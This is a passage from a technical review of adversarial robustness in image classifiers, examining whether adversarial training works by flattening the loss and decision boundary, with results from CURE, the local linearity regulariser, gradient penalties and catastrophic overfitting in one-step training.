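The averages combine opposite movements of the boundary. Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept approaching them under both kinds of training. This is progress, because the boundary must pass over a misclassified image before the network can label it correctly. But *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial training moves the boundary away from some vulnerable points and towards many others, whose margins shrink as a result.

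Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in many directions from each image. They compared two ResNet-50s on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classified correctly. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted label while keeping all colour values within the valid range. It then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions.

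Their accuracy figures translate into the number of images, out of 100, that a perturbation of a given Euclidean length can fool:

| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

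On 89 images, perturbations of length 0.25 fooled the ordinary network in at least ten perpendicular directions. The adversarially trained network had almost no such images, even with perturbations of length 0.5.

Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the 50 directions for each image to see what lay between those directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly, with little fluctuation, as they included more directions. Adversarial examples near natural images therefore fill large connected regions, which contradicts the early idea that they sit in isolated pockets. The distances cover only boundary points with valid pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other.

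The search also tests linearity. In a ten-class linear classifier, nine flat boundaries separate an image's class from the other classes. Once the search has used the nine directions perpendicular to these boundaries, a step perpendicular to all nine directions leaves the score differences unchanged, so the search would find at most nine perturbations (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image in both networks, so even the adversarially trained network is far from linear at the distances the later perturbations reach. Within that network's training budget of 0.5, however, the tenth direction gave an adversarial example for only four images.

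### Curvature of the boundary

Until recently, most of the evidence that adversarial training flattens the boundary itself came from pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices through the input space, each containing the shortest path to the boundary and one random direction, and the boundary looked flatter after fine-tuning. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) states that adversarially trained networks have boundaries with lower mean curvature, but the eigenvalues it reproduces in support are those of the loss, not the boundary.

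Paiton and colleagues computed the principal curvatures of the boundary in versions of the two networks with smooth ELU activations, using 50 of their 100 images and ten adversarial directions for each. They examined near boundary points, which lie between a test image and an adversarial version of it, and far boundary points, which lie between two test images.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, but more so near the images. The two networks' boundaries differed most within the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions. In random subspaces, even the ordinarily trained network's boundary bent less, and the two boundaries were more alike. Slices along random directions, like those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, therefore probably understate the flattening.

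The individual curvatures were smaller, and not just their average, so the perimeter penalty alone does not explain the flattening.

Every boundary point had both positive curvatures, in directions where the boundary bends towards the image, and negative curvatures, in directions where it bends away. The ordinary network's boundary tended to have a negative mean curvature near the images. A boundary with a negative mean curvature can still bend strongly towards the image in some directions. For example, if ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 2 and the other 3,061 are −0.01, their sum is 20 − 30.6 = −10.6, so the mean is negative.

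Those few directions matter to an attacker. Let d be the distance to the nearest boundary point, and take a short step of length t sideways from there, in a direction with curvature κ. The boundary has moved ½κt² closer to the image's side, so its squared distance from the image is

t² + (d − ½κt²)² ≈ d² + (1 − κd)t².

If κ is close to 1/d, the distance hardly grows, and the attacker has a wide range of perturbations of almost minimal length. If κ is zero, the distance grows as it would for a flat boundary, and if κ is negative, it grows faster. A few large positive curvatures create opportunities for the attacker even when many others are slightly negative.

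The formula depends on κd, the product of curvature and distance, so lower curvature alone does not show that a boundary is flatter relative to its distance. If adversarial training simply enlarged the region around each image eightfold without changing its shape, every curvature would fall to an eighth and κd would stay the same. The distances in the table suggest that some of the flattening may be of this kind. By interpolation between the rows, half the images are vulnerable at a length of about 0.11 in the first direction and 0.17 in the tenth for the ordinary network, and at about 0.84 and 1.5 for the adversarially trained one. The tenth distance is therefore about 1.6 times the first in the ordinary network and 1.8 times in the adversarially trained one. These ratios are much closer together than the distances themselves, though they are rough and do not purely measure bending, since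 later directions may lead to a different class. Reporting κd at each boundary point would show how much of the flattening remains once the effect of enlargement is removed.

Training method influenced curvature much more than architecture did. Paiton and colleagues repeated the analysis with two copies of WideResNet-70-16, a far larger network, and each training method gave curvatures similar to those in the smaller network. Because of the larger network's size, they tested only ten images and eight directions per image. The comparison also covers only residual networks. They used one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, they trained five copies of each network from different random weights, and the distances varied less between copies than between images.

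### Straight paths through a network's representation

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measure the curvature of the path a network's activations follow during a video, rather than the curvature of a loss surface or decision boundary. They record the internal activations xₜ for each frame and compute the change from the previous frame, vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. They define curvature as the average angle between successive changes. In all the image classifiers they tested, adversarial training reduced this angle compared with ordinary training. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, larger reductions were associated with higher robust accuracy.

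This curvature describes a path through the space of activations, and it can change even if the network is linear in its input. Suppose a two-pixel video changes first by (1, 1) and then by (1, −1), which is a turn of 90°. A linear layer that sets the second pixel to zero maps both changes to (1, 0), so the path becomes straight. A different linear layer could make a path bend more. The frames of a video are also usually much farther apart than the points within a perturbation budget. Harrington and colleagues found another property that correlates with adversarial training, but their finding is not evidence that the loss or the decision boundary is flat near an image.

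### Flatter near the data, more complicated overall?

Mądry and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the robust boundary is "significantly more complicated". In their drawing, a straight line separates two classes of points but cuts through the ℓ∞ boxes around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes has to wind between them. Their experimental evidence, the failure of small networks under PGD training, is indirect.

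A numerical version of the drawing shows that the two conclusions are compatible. Suppose the budget is 0.3, with points of class A at (0, 0.1), (2, 0.1), (4, 0.1) and so on, and points of class B at (1, −0.1), (3, −0.1) and so on. The line y = 0 separates the classes but is only 0.1 away from every point. A robust boundary must pass at or below −0.2 under each point of class A and at or above 0.2 over each point of class B. The simplest such boundary has flat stretches at these two heights, joined by diagonals.

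This boundary is about 17% longer than the straight line and has two corners for every data point. But the part nearest each point is the middle of a flat stretch, where the curvature is zero, so measurements at the nearest boundary points would miss all the added complexity.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is a more extreme case. With Euclidean distance, its boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two training examples with different labels. The boundary curves only at the edges where pieces meet, but with tens of thousands of images it can have an enormous number of pieces. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares such a classifier with three small ReLU networks trained in the ordinary way. The networks had much simpler boundaries and were much less robust. The paper points out that a complex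 boundary does not necessarily require a classifier that is complex in the statistical sense. Needing a larger network is therefore not reliable evidence of a more complicated boundary.

This shows that a boundary can be flat near the data and complicated overall, but not why adversarial training would make it flatter than before, because the straight line in the drawing had no curvature to lose. For training to flatten it, an ordinary network's boundary must have fine bends, unnecessary for its accuracy, near the images. The curvatures that Paiton and colleagues measured in ordinary networks suggest that it does. Adversarial training could then remove bends that are small compared with the budget and add larger ones where the boxes of different classes come close together. The perimeter theory leads to the same division between small and large bends.

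The evidence for the first half of this account is much better than for the second. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the variety of classes near an image, which supports greater overall complexity. They measured this variety by the entropy of the neighbouring labels, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly over the classes. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and for six of ten in the larger network. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98. An image with more classes around it is also surrounded by more separate pieces of boundary. Principal curvature calculations treat one pair of classes at a time, so they leave out the edges where these pieces meet.

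However, the boundary also became flatter between pairs of test images, where a more winding boundary might be expected to curve more. This is weak counter-evidence, because a sample of points on a boundary with long flat stretches and few sharp corners would rarely include a corner. Counting label changes along the whole line between two images would be more informative, and the method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* can find all of them exactly for a ReLU network. If the account is right, adversarial training should reduce the number of label changes close to the images but not the total along the line.

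### Separating curvature from steepness and distance

The measurements all show that adversarial training with a sufficiently strong attack lowers curvature near natural images. They come from different groups, involve different training attacks, and cover the Hessian of the loss, γ and the decision boundary. They don't show how much of the robustness comes from the lower curvature, because steepness and distance changed too.

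The lower bound in Theorem 1 gives some idea of how the changes interact. The table combines the average gradients and Hessians from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, with the loss gap set at 0.69 and the size of the Hessian used in place of its largest eigenvalue.

| Gradient length | Curvature | Smallest perturbation, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7 (ordinary) | 10⁶ (ordinary) | 0.0011 |
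| 0.31 (adversarial) | 10⁶ (ordinary) | 0.0012 |
| 28.7 (ordinary) | 0.75 (adversarial) | 0.024 |
| 0.31 (adversarial) | 0.75 (adversarial) | 1.0 |

In this quadratic model, reducing the gradient alone hardly changes the bound, reducing the curvature alone raises it about twentyfold, and reducing both raises it nearly 900-fold. Most of the gain therefore requires both reductions. These numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, because the averages are heavily skewed, some of the curvature may be downward and therefore harmless, and a quadratic with such a large second derivative is unlikely to describe the loss beyond a tiny distance.

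Greater distance to the boundary could also cause some of the flatness, rather than the reverse. Adversarial training directly teaches a network to keep its loss low throughout the perturbation budget, which pushes the boundary away from the images. At the nearest boundary point, a distance d from the image, positive curvature cannot exceed 1/d, so when the typical distance grows from 0.11 to 0.84, this limit falls from about 9 to about 1.2. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in a footnote that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, and that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to reach than a flat one. They still consider flatness more than a by-product, because some researchers have obtained comparable robustness by penalising curvature without using adversarial examples.

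## Experiments that penalise curvature directly

A more direct test of whether low curvature protects a network is to train it on natural images with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial training. If low curvature causes robustness, the network should also resist attacks. If low curvature is only a side effect, the penalty should flatten the loss without giving much protection. If the penalty also changes something else, the experiment can't establish whether curvature is the cause.

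### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this test with a method called CURE (curvature regularisation). They began with the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian H, which is zero only if the loss has no curvature in any direction. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with normally distributed entries. Estimating this average would take a backward pass for every direction, and most directions have hardly any curvature. They therefore used a single direction, the sign of the input gradient, along which the loss tends to curve strongly.

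For each training image, CURE works as follows.

1. Compute the input gradient at the natural image.
2. Take the sign of each entry and scale the result to Euclidean length 1. This is the direction z.
3. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the input gradient there.
4. Add a multiple of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the ordinary loss on the natural image.
5. Update the weights to reduce this sum.

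The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points, however steep the loss is. The shifted image lies on the line that FGSM follows, but CURE does not train the network to classify it correctly. That difference matters because the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM were not robust to PGD.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then keeping it fixed. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of Euclidean length 1.5 changes each colour value by only 0.027, about one three-hundredth of the budget of 8. On a 0–1 scale, the same step would change each value by about 7/255, nearly the whole budget. The 0–1 scale fits better with their stated aim of measuring curvature over the distance an attacker covers.

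The robust accuracies in this table are for CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, robust | Wide network, robust | ResNet-18, natural | Wide network, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the wide one. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch on their own schedule, so the results being compared differ in more than the method. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

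Curvature fell as robust accuracy rose during fine-tuning, and the final Hessian eigenvalues closely resembled those of the network fine-tuned on DeepFool examples. Tests with longer PGD runs and a gradient-free attack showed no clear sign of gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the drop in curvature drives the increase in robustness and is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training. They suggested that the remaining gap may come from effects beyond second order, which their analysis leaves out, and from a poor choice of h or the penalty's weight.

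### A closer comparison with adversarial training

Qin and colleagues retested CURE with a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and restarts 20 times. Under this attack, the published CURE method had 37.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the published version of adversarial training had 44.5%.

Qin and colleagues then retrained the same wide network with each method, using smooth softplus activations and a different learning-rate schedule. CURE rose to 45.4% and adversarial training to 48.8%, which cut the gap from 7.0 percentage points to 3.4. They credited the schedule with most of the improvement, so part of CURE's original shortfall came from training details. A gap remained on a larger network, where CURE reached 45.5% and adversarial training 49.8%.

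### The local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues' own method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises the local linearity error γ instead of a difference between gradients. For each image, it first searches the perturbation budget for the point δ* where the linear prediction of the loss is most wrong. The search starts at a random point and takes projected gradient steps, as PGD does, but it climbs the prediction error instead of the loss. The training objective is then

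L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|.

The λ term penalises departure from linearity, and the μ term penalises steepness in the direction of δ*. They correspond to the two parts of the bound in Proposition 4.1.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, LLR reached 52.8% robust accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 50.5% for TRADES on the same network. A published TRADES network of a different size scored 52.6% under the same evaluation, so LLR led the best existing method by only 0.2 percentage points.

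The advantage was larger on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate on natural images (72.7% against 69.2%). The evaluation used only 1,000 images, but the 7.3-point gap in robust accuracy is too large to be sampling error. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 of Google's TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. Most of this fivefold speed-up came from using a two-step search instead of a 30-step one. The best CIFAR-10 result needed 15 steps, so it did not save a comparable amount of training time. With an ImageNet budget of 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR was 13 points less accurate on natural images.

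Qin and colleagues also trained networks without the gradient term:

| Training | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| LLR, γ only | 49.4% | 41.3% |
| LLR, both terms | 51.1% | 47.0% |

The penalty on γ was enough to match adversarial training. LLR beat adversarial training by 7.3 points on ImageNet, but 5.7 of those points came from the gradient term.

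When the search for the perturbed point was limited to two steps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 0.0% robust accuracy, while LLR with only the γ term gave 44.5% and kept 90.5% accuracy on natural images. The choice of penalty at the perturbed point can therefore matter a great deal, even when the search is weak. With a single step, LLR also failed, with 1.6% robust accuracy.

These results look like stronger support for the causal claim than CURE's, but LLR is a less clean test because its inner search brings back much of adversarial training. Proposition 4.1 implies that

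L(x + δ*) ≤ L(x) + γ + |g·δ*|.

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave the natural loss a weight of 2, γ a weight of 4 and the gradient term a weight of 3. Half of their objective is then L(x) + 2γ + 1.5|g·δ*|, which is at least as large as the loss at the deliberately chosen perturbed image x + δ*. Training that makes the objective small therefore makes that loss small too.

The problem remains even without the gradient term. When the network is confident and its gradient is negligible, a small γ is nearly equivalent to robustness. The search for δ* is then nearly the same as an ordinary PGD attack, and penalising γ is nearly the same as penalising the attack's success. LLR shows that a linearity penalty can replace the usual adversarial loss, but not that linearity protects a network that was never trained against a search for harmful perturbations.

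### Penalties on the size of the gradient

If reducing curvature were the main cause of robustness, penalising only the steepness of the loss should help much less than penalising its curvature. Penalising steepness is an older idea than CURE. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, trace it to Drucker and LeCun, who used it in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed it as a defence in 2018, adding the squared Euclidean length of the input gradient to the loss. Early results were mixed, and such penalties did not match multi-step adversarial training.

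Finlay and Oberman derived a relation between the two methods that shows where curvature comes in. Suppose an attacker may use a perturbation of any length r but pays a cost of r²/(2s), where a larger s makes long perturbations cheaper. If the gradient has length G and the upward curvature of the loss never exceeds C, the attacker's net gain is at most

Gr + ½Cr² − r²/(2s).

When sC is below 1, the largest value of this expression is

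sG² / (2(1 − sC)).

The worst-case loss is then at most the natural loss plus a multiple of the squared gradient length, which is the term the penalty adds. But the multiple grows without limit as C approaches 1/s, so a gradient penalty can replace adversarial training only if something else keeps the curvature low.

Their own implementation does some of that. To avoid differentiating the gradient a second time, they replaced its squared length with

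[ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h ]²,

where d is the gradient scaled to length 1. To second order, the expression in brackets is ‖g‖ + ½h dᵀHd, so this "gradient" penalty also acts on curvature along the gradient. Finlay and Oberman reported robustness competitive with adversarial training, and an ImageNet training time only 50% longer than ordinary training.

A cleaner version, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalises the ℓ1 norm of the exact gradient at natural images. The researchers trained a Swin transformer, an image network with smooth activations, on ImageNet and evaluated it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which have no access to gradients.

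| Budget | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

At the largest of these budgets, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the training time, without using any perturbed images in training. Its shortfall grew with the budget, as one would expect from a penalty on the slope at the image itself, which has less control over the slope farther away. However, the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and one trained at a smaller budget might have done better in the first two rows.

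The activation function made a large difference. With the gradient penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 6.8% robust accuracy using ReLUs and 30.0% using GELU, a smooth alternative. The GELU result was close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. The ReLU network's accuracy on natural images also collapsed, to 16.9%. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence of an optimisation problem than of the idea that small gradients protect a network only if its slope cannot change abruptly. The researchers attribute the failure to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable, which leaves gradient descent without a reliable way to reduce the penalty.

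These results weaken the case for curvature as the main cause, but they don't isolate steepness either, because a gradient penalty can also lower curvature. In a smaller network, Srinivas and colleagues found that such a penalty cut normalised curvature to about a third. The researchers who trained the Swin transformer also trained a network so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising steepness or curvature. That network kept 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, so penalising another property of the gradient can produce a good deal of robustness.

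### Networks built for low curvature

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to varying curvature and steepness separately. Their low-curvature networks use a centred form of softplus,

(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2).

This function approaches the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero, and the ReLU as β grows. Each activation layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values of β. The design also limits how much the linear and batch-normalisation layers can amplify their inputs, because the network's curvature depends on the slopes of its layers as well as on the activations. Training needs no perturbed images or second derivatives, and an epoch took 1.6 times as long as for a standard network.

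They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and attacked them with PGD under small ℓ2 budgets. All the networks in the table classified between 76% and 78% of natural images correctly, so natural accuracy explains little of the differences in robustness.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Robust at 0.1 | Robust at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
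| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature design cut normalised curvature to about a quarter but left the gradient slightly larger, and it hardly improved robustness. The gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 22 points at a budget of 0.2, even though it left more normalised curvature than the low-curvature design. Combining the two added another 4.6 points. Lower curvature thus helped more in a network that already had small gradients, although the gain was modest.

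CURE and the gradient penalty shrank the gradient to the same average length, and their robust accuracies were within one point of each other at both budgets. CURE even had somewhat higher normalised curvature. This is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation of CURE, because it suggests that most of CURE's benefit at these budgets came from making the loss less steep.

The quadratic model predicts a larger effect of curvature than the experiments found. With a loss gap of 0.69 and the average gradients and Hessians that Srinivas and colleagues measured, the lower bound in Theorem 1 rises by two thirds, from 0.012 for the standard network to 0.020 for the low-curvature design. The bound is 0.050 for the combined method and 0.039 for adversarial training, although adversarial training was more robust. This mismatch probably arises because the measurements are averages over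 images that vary widely, and because the quadratic approximation holds only close to each image.

Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for ℓ2 robustness. Their supporting proposition gives an upper limit on how much the loss can change, so it shows only that a small gradient and low curvature are together sufficient. A loss with strong downward curvature could be just as robust. The experiments also leave open whether curvature matters more at larger budgets. Their ℓ2 budget of 0.2 is small next to the ℓ∞ box of 8/255, whose corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image.

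### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still penalises curvature, but often for purposes other than resisting attacks. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, measures how fast a network's derivatives grow from one order to the next and adds a penalty on that rate. On MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset, the penalty produced flatter functions and better-calibrated confidence than a method that optimises for flatness in the weights. Neither result measures adversarial robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, which concerns the stability of explanations for a network's predictions, found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower.

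*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* tests whether extra flatness helps a network that already trains on adversarial examples. The researchers varied the largest second derivative of the activation function from 1 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with several forms of adversarial training. Robust accuracy was highest when this value was between about 4 and 10. They concluded that activations with too little curvature limit what the network can express.

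That explanation is doubtful for the softplus activations used in the experiment. A network with softplus units of one sharpness can match any other sharpness by rescaling the units' inputs and outputs, so sharpness affects training rather than which functions the network can represent. The experiment does show that flatter activations do not always improve adversarial training, but each setting had only one training run.

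*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same schedule and no additional data. Under AutoAttack, PGD training with averaged weights kept 50.5% accuracy. GradAlign and ELLE, which add linearity penalties to one-step adversarial training, kept 48.0% and 32.5%, though ELLE's result varied widely between runs. NuAT, which penalises the difference between a network's outputs on natural and perturbed images, kept 50.1% and trained in less than half the time PGD training took.

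The benchmark includes neither CURE nor LLR, and their older scores cannot replace the missing results. PGD training without averaged weights reached only 44.3% there, so a change in the training recipe can change a score by more than the 3.4 points that separated CURE from adversarial training in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reached 50.45% on the same task, the best result so far among the fast methods in this comparison. The method adds two penalties to the ordinary loss on natural images, both based on how much the scores change between each image and a one-step adversarial example. Like the TRADES penalty, they penalise any change in the output, whether it comes from slope or curvature. The method also resets the weights to their running average if robustness suddenly drops. The linearity penalties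 in the benchmark have not overtaken methods of this kind, and the leading fast methods still train with adversarial examples.

### How far the causal claim holds

A two-class linear classifier shows why a curvature penalty also tends to shrink gradients. Its boundary is already flat, but CURE's penalty is not zero, because the cross-entropy is curved. For the classifier from the first section, with h set to 1.5 on the 0–1 scale, halving the weights and the bias cuts the penalty to about a sixteenth. This makes the classifier less steep and less confident but does not move its boundary.

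In a deep network, the ordinary loss penalises a general drop in confidence. Training can still lower both this loss and the curvature penalty by making the scores less sensitive to changes that matter little for the correct label, which moves the boundary away from the images. In that case, the robustness that CURE produces is real, but it comes from both lower sensitivity and lower curvature, not from lower curvature alone.

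Networks trained with CURE remained less robust than adversarially trained ones, even though their Hessian eigenvalues were much like those of an adversarially fine-tuned network. If curvature alone determined robustness, the two should have been about equally robust. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used their own DeepFool-trained network to compare eigenvalues and Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks to compare robust accuracy. The gap in robustness may therefore reflect properties that the eigenvalues miss, such as the behaviour of the loss farther from the image, or a difference between the two forms of adversarial training.

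The CURE and LLR penalties act on the loss, so experiments with them do not test whether the decision boundary is flat. Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature, but only in ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. Applying their method to a network trained with CURE would show whether flattening the loss near natural images also flattens the boundary.

The experiments support the claim that penalties lowering both curvature and gradient length can produce much of the robustness of adversarial training, and that lower curvature adds to the benefit of a small gradient. This is narrower than the claim Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made. To measure how much curvature contributes on its own at the usual budget of 8/255, researchers would need to repeat Srinivas and colleagues' comparison at that budget, varying the normalised curvature while holding the average gradient length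 fixed.

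## One-step training and the sudden loss of local linearity

Adversarial training with FGSM can destroy the linearity of the loss, often within a single epoch, while the images, architecture and training attack stay the same. This change is unintended, unlike the effect of a curvature penalty, and it lets researchers observe what happens to robustness when linearity disappears.

An early case is the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of natural test images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. The FGSM perturbations made images easier to classify, so most were no longer adversarial.

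### How a bent loss defeats a one-step attack

FGSM training lowers the loss at a single point for each image, x + ε sign(g), which depends on the network's gradient g. Training can therefore lower this loss either by making the network robust to every perturbation within the budget ε, or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM leads to a point where the loss is low. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called the second solution a "degenerate global minimum". A flexible enough network can bring its training loss close to zero this way and remain vulnerable.

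The two-pixel loss from the section on PGD shows how this happens. Replace its coefficient of 30 with a number k that training can change:

L = 1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ − kδ₁δ₂.

With ε = 0.1, the gradient at the natural image is (2, 1) for every k, so FGSM always raises both pixels by 0.1.

| k | Loss at the FGSM point | Highest loss in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
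| 60 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Gradient descent on the FGSM loss would keep raising k. Up to k = 10, this also lowers the highest loss in the box, but beyond that the highest loss rises while the FGSM loss keeps falling. The loss and gradient at the natural image are the same in every row, so the rise comes entirely from the bending.

Tramèr and colleagues found such a solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet with a variant of FGSM aimed at the least likely class. This one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the network trained against it. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The attack failed because the input gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction. The gradient had not vanished, as it does when someone multiplies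 a network's scores by a million, and was longer than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10).

The network also misclassified 36.3% of the one-step examples transferred from an undefended Inception v4, but 26.6% of those made on the network itself, which is the usual warning sign of gradient masking. To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data, because training one network cannot change the loss surface of another.

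### Random starts

In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived one-step training with a small change. They started each FGSM step at a random point in the box instead of at the natural image, then projected the result back onto the box. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
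|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the natural image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 50.69% |

The best one-step run took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training with the same speed-ups. A shorter schedule reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes.

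Training on a weak attack can produce real robustness, at least on MNIST, where gradient masking does not explain the success of random-start FGSM. Wong and colleagues tested small networks with an exact verification method, which accounts for every perturbation in the budget and so does not rely on gradients. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

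Wong and colleagues also found that the networks in the failing runs first gained robustness to PGD and then suddenly lost it, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping a run just before the collapse preserved some of the robustness (38.9% for FGSM started from the natural image). The collapse also destroys robustness on the training images, unlike robust overfitting, which is a gradual decline in robustness on test images during long training.

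They attributed the benefit of random starts to diversity. FGSM from the natural image produces only corners of the box, whereas random starts also produce points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation from ten-step PGD to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so a network does not need training points inside the box.

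They proposed instead that random starts help by making perturbations shorter, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a step size of α = aε, the root-mean-square length of the projected perturbation, as a fraction of the length of an FGSM perturbation, is

√(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6).

At Wong and colleagues' preferred step size of 10/255, a is 1.25 and the fraction is 0.89, so the perturbation is about as long as an ordinary FGSM step of 7/255. At 16/255, the fraction is exactly 1 and the perturbation is not shortened, which matches the failure in the table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for random starts.

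Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, kept the random start but left out the projection onto the box. With a step size equal to ε, the typical perturbation is then about 1.15 times as long as FGSM's, compared with 0.82 times with projection. Yet robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training worked at budgets of up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. A random start may also help because it moves the point where the gradient is computed away from the natural image. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that a small random step moves an attack out of the sharply curved region around the image.

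Random starts don't prevent the collapse, but they raise the perturbation budget at which it occurs. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255.

### The collapse, epoch by epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one FGSM run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The collapse came around epoch 23.

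| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. The gradient kept nearly the same direction throughout the box, so 50 PGD steps could raise the loss little more than one FGSM step. This is direct evidence that local linearity limits what an attack can gain by following the gradient for longer. It does not show whether the network is robust, because a linear loss can still be steep.

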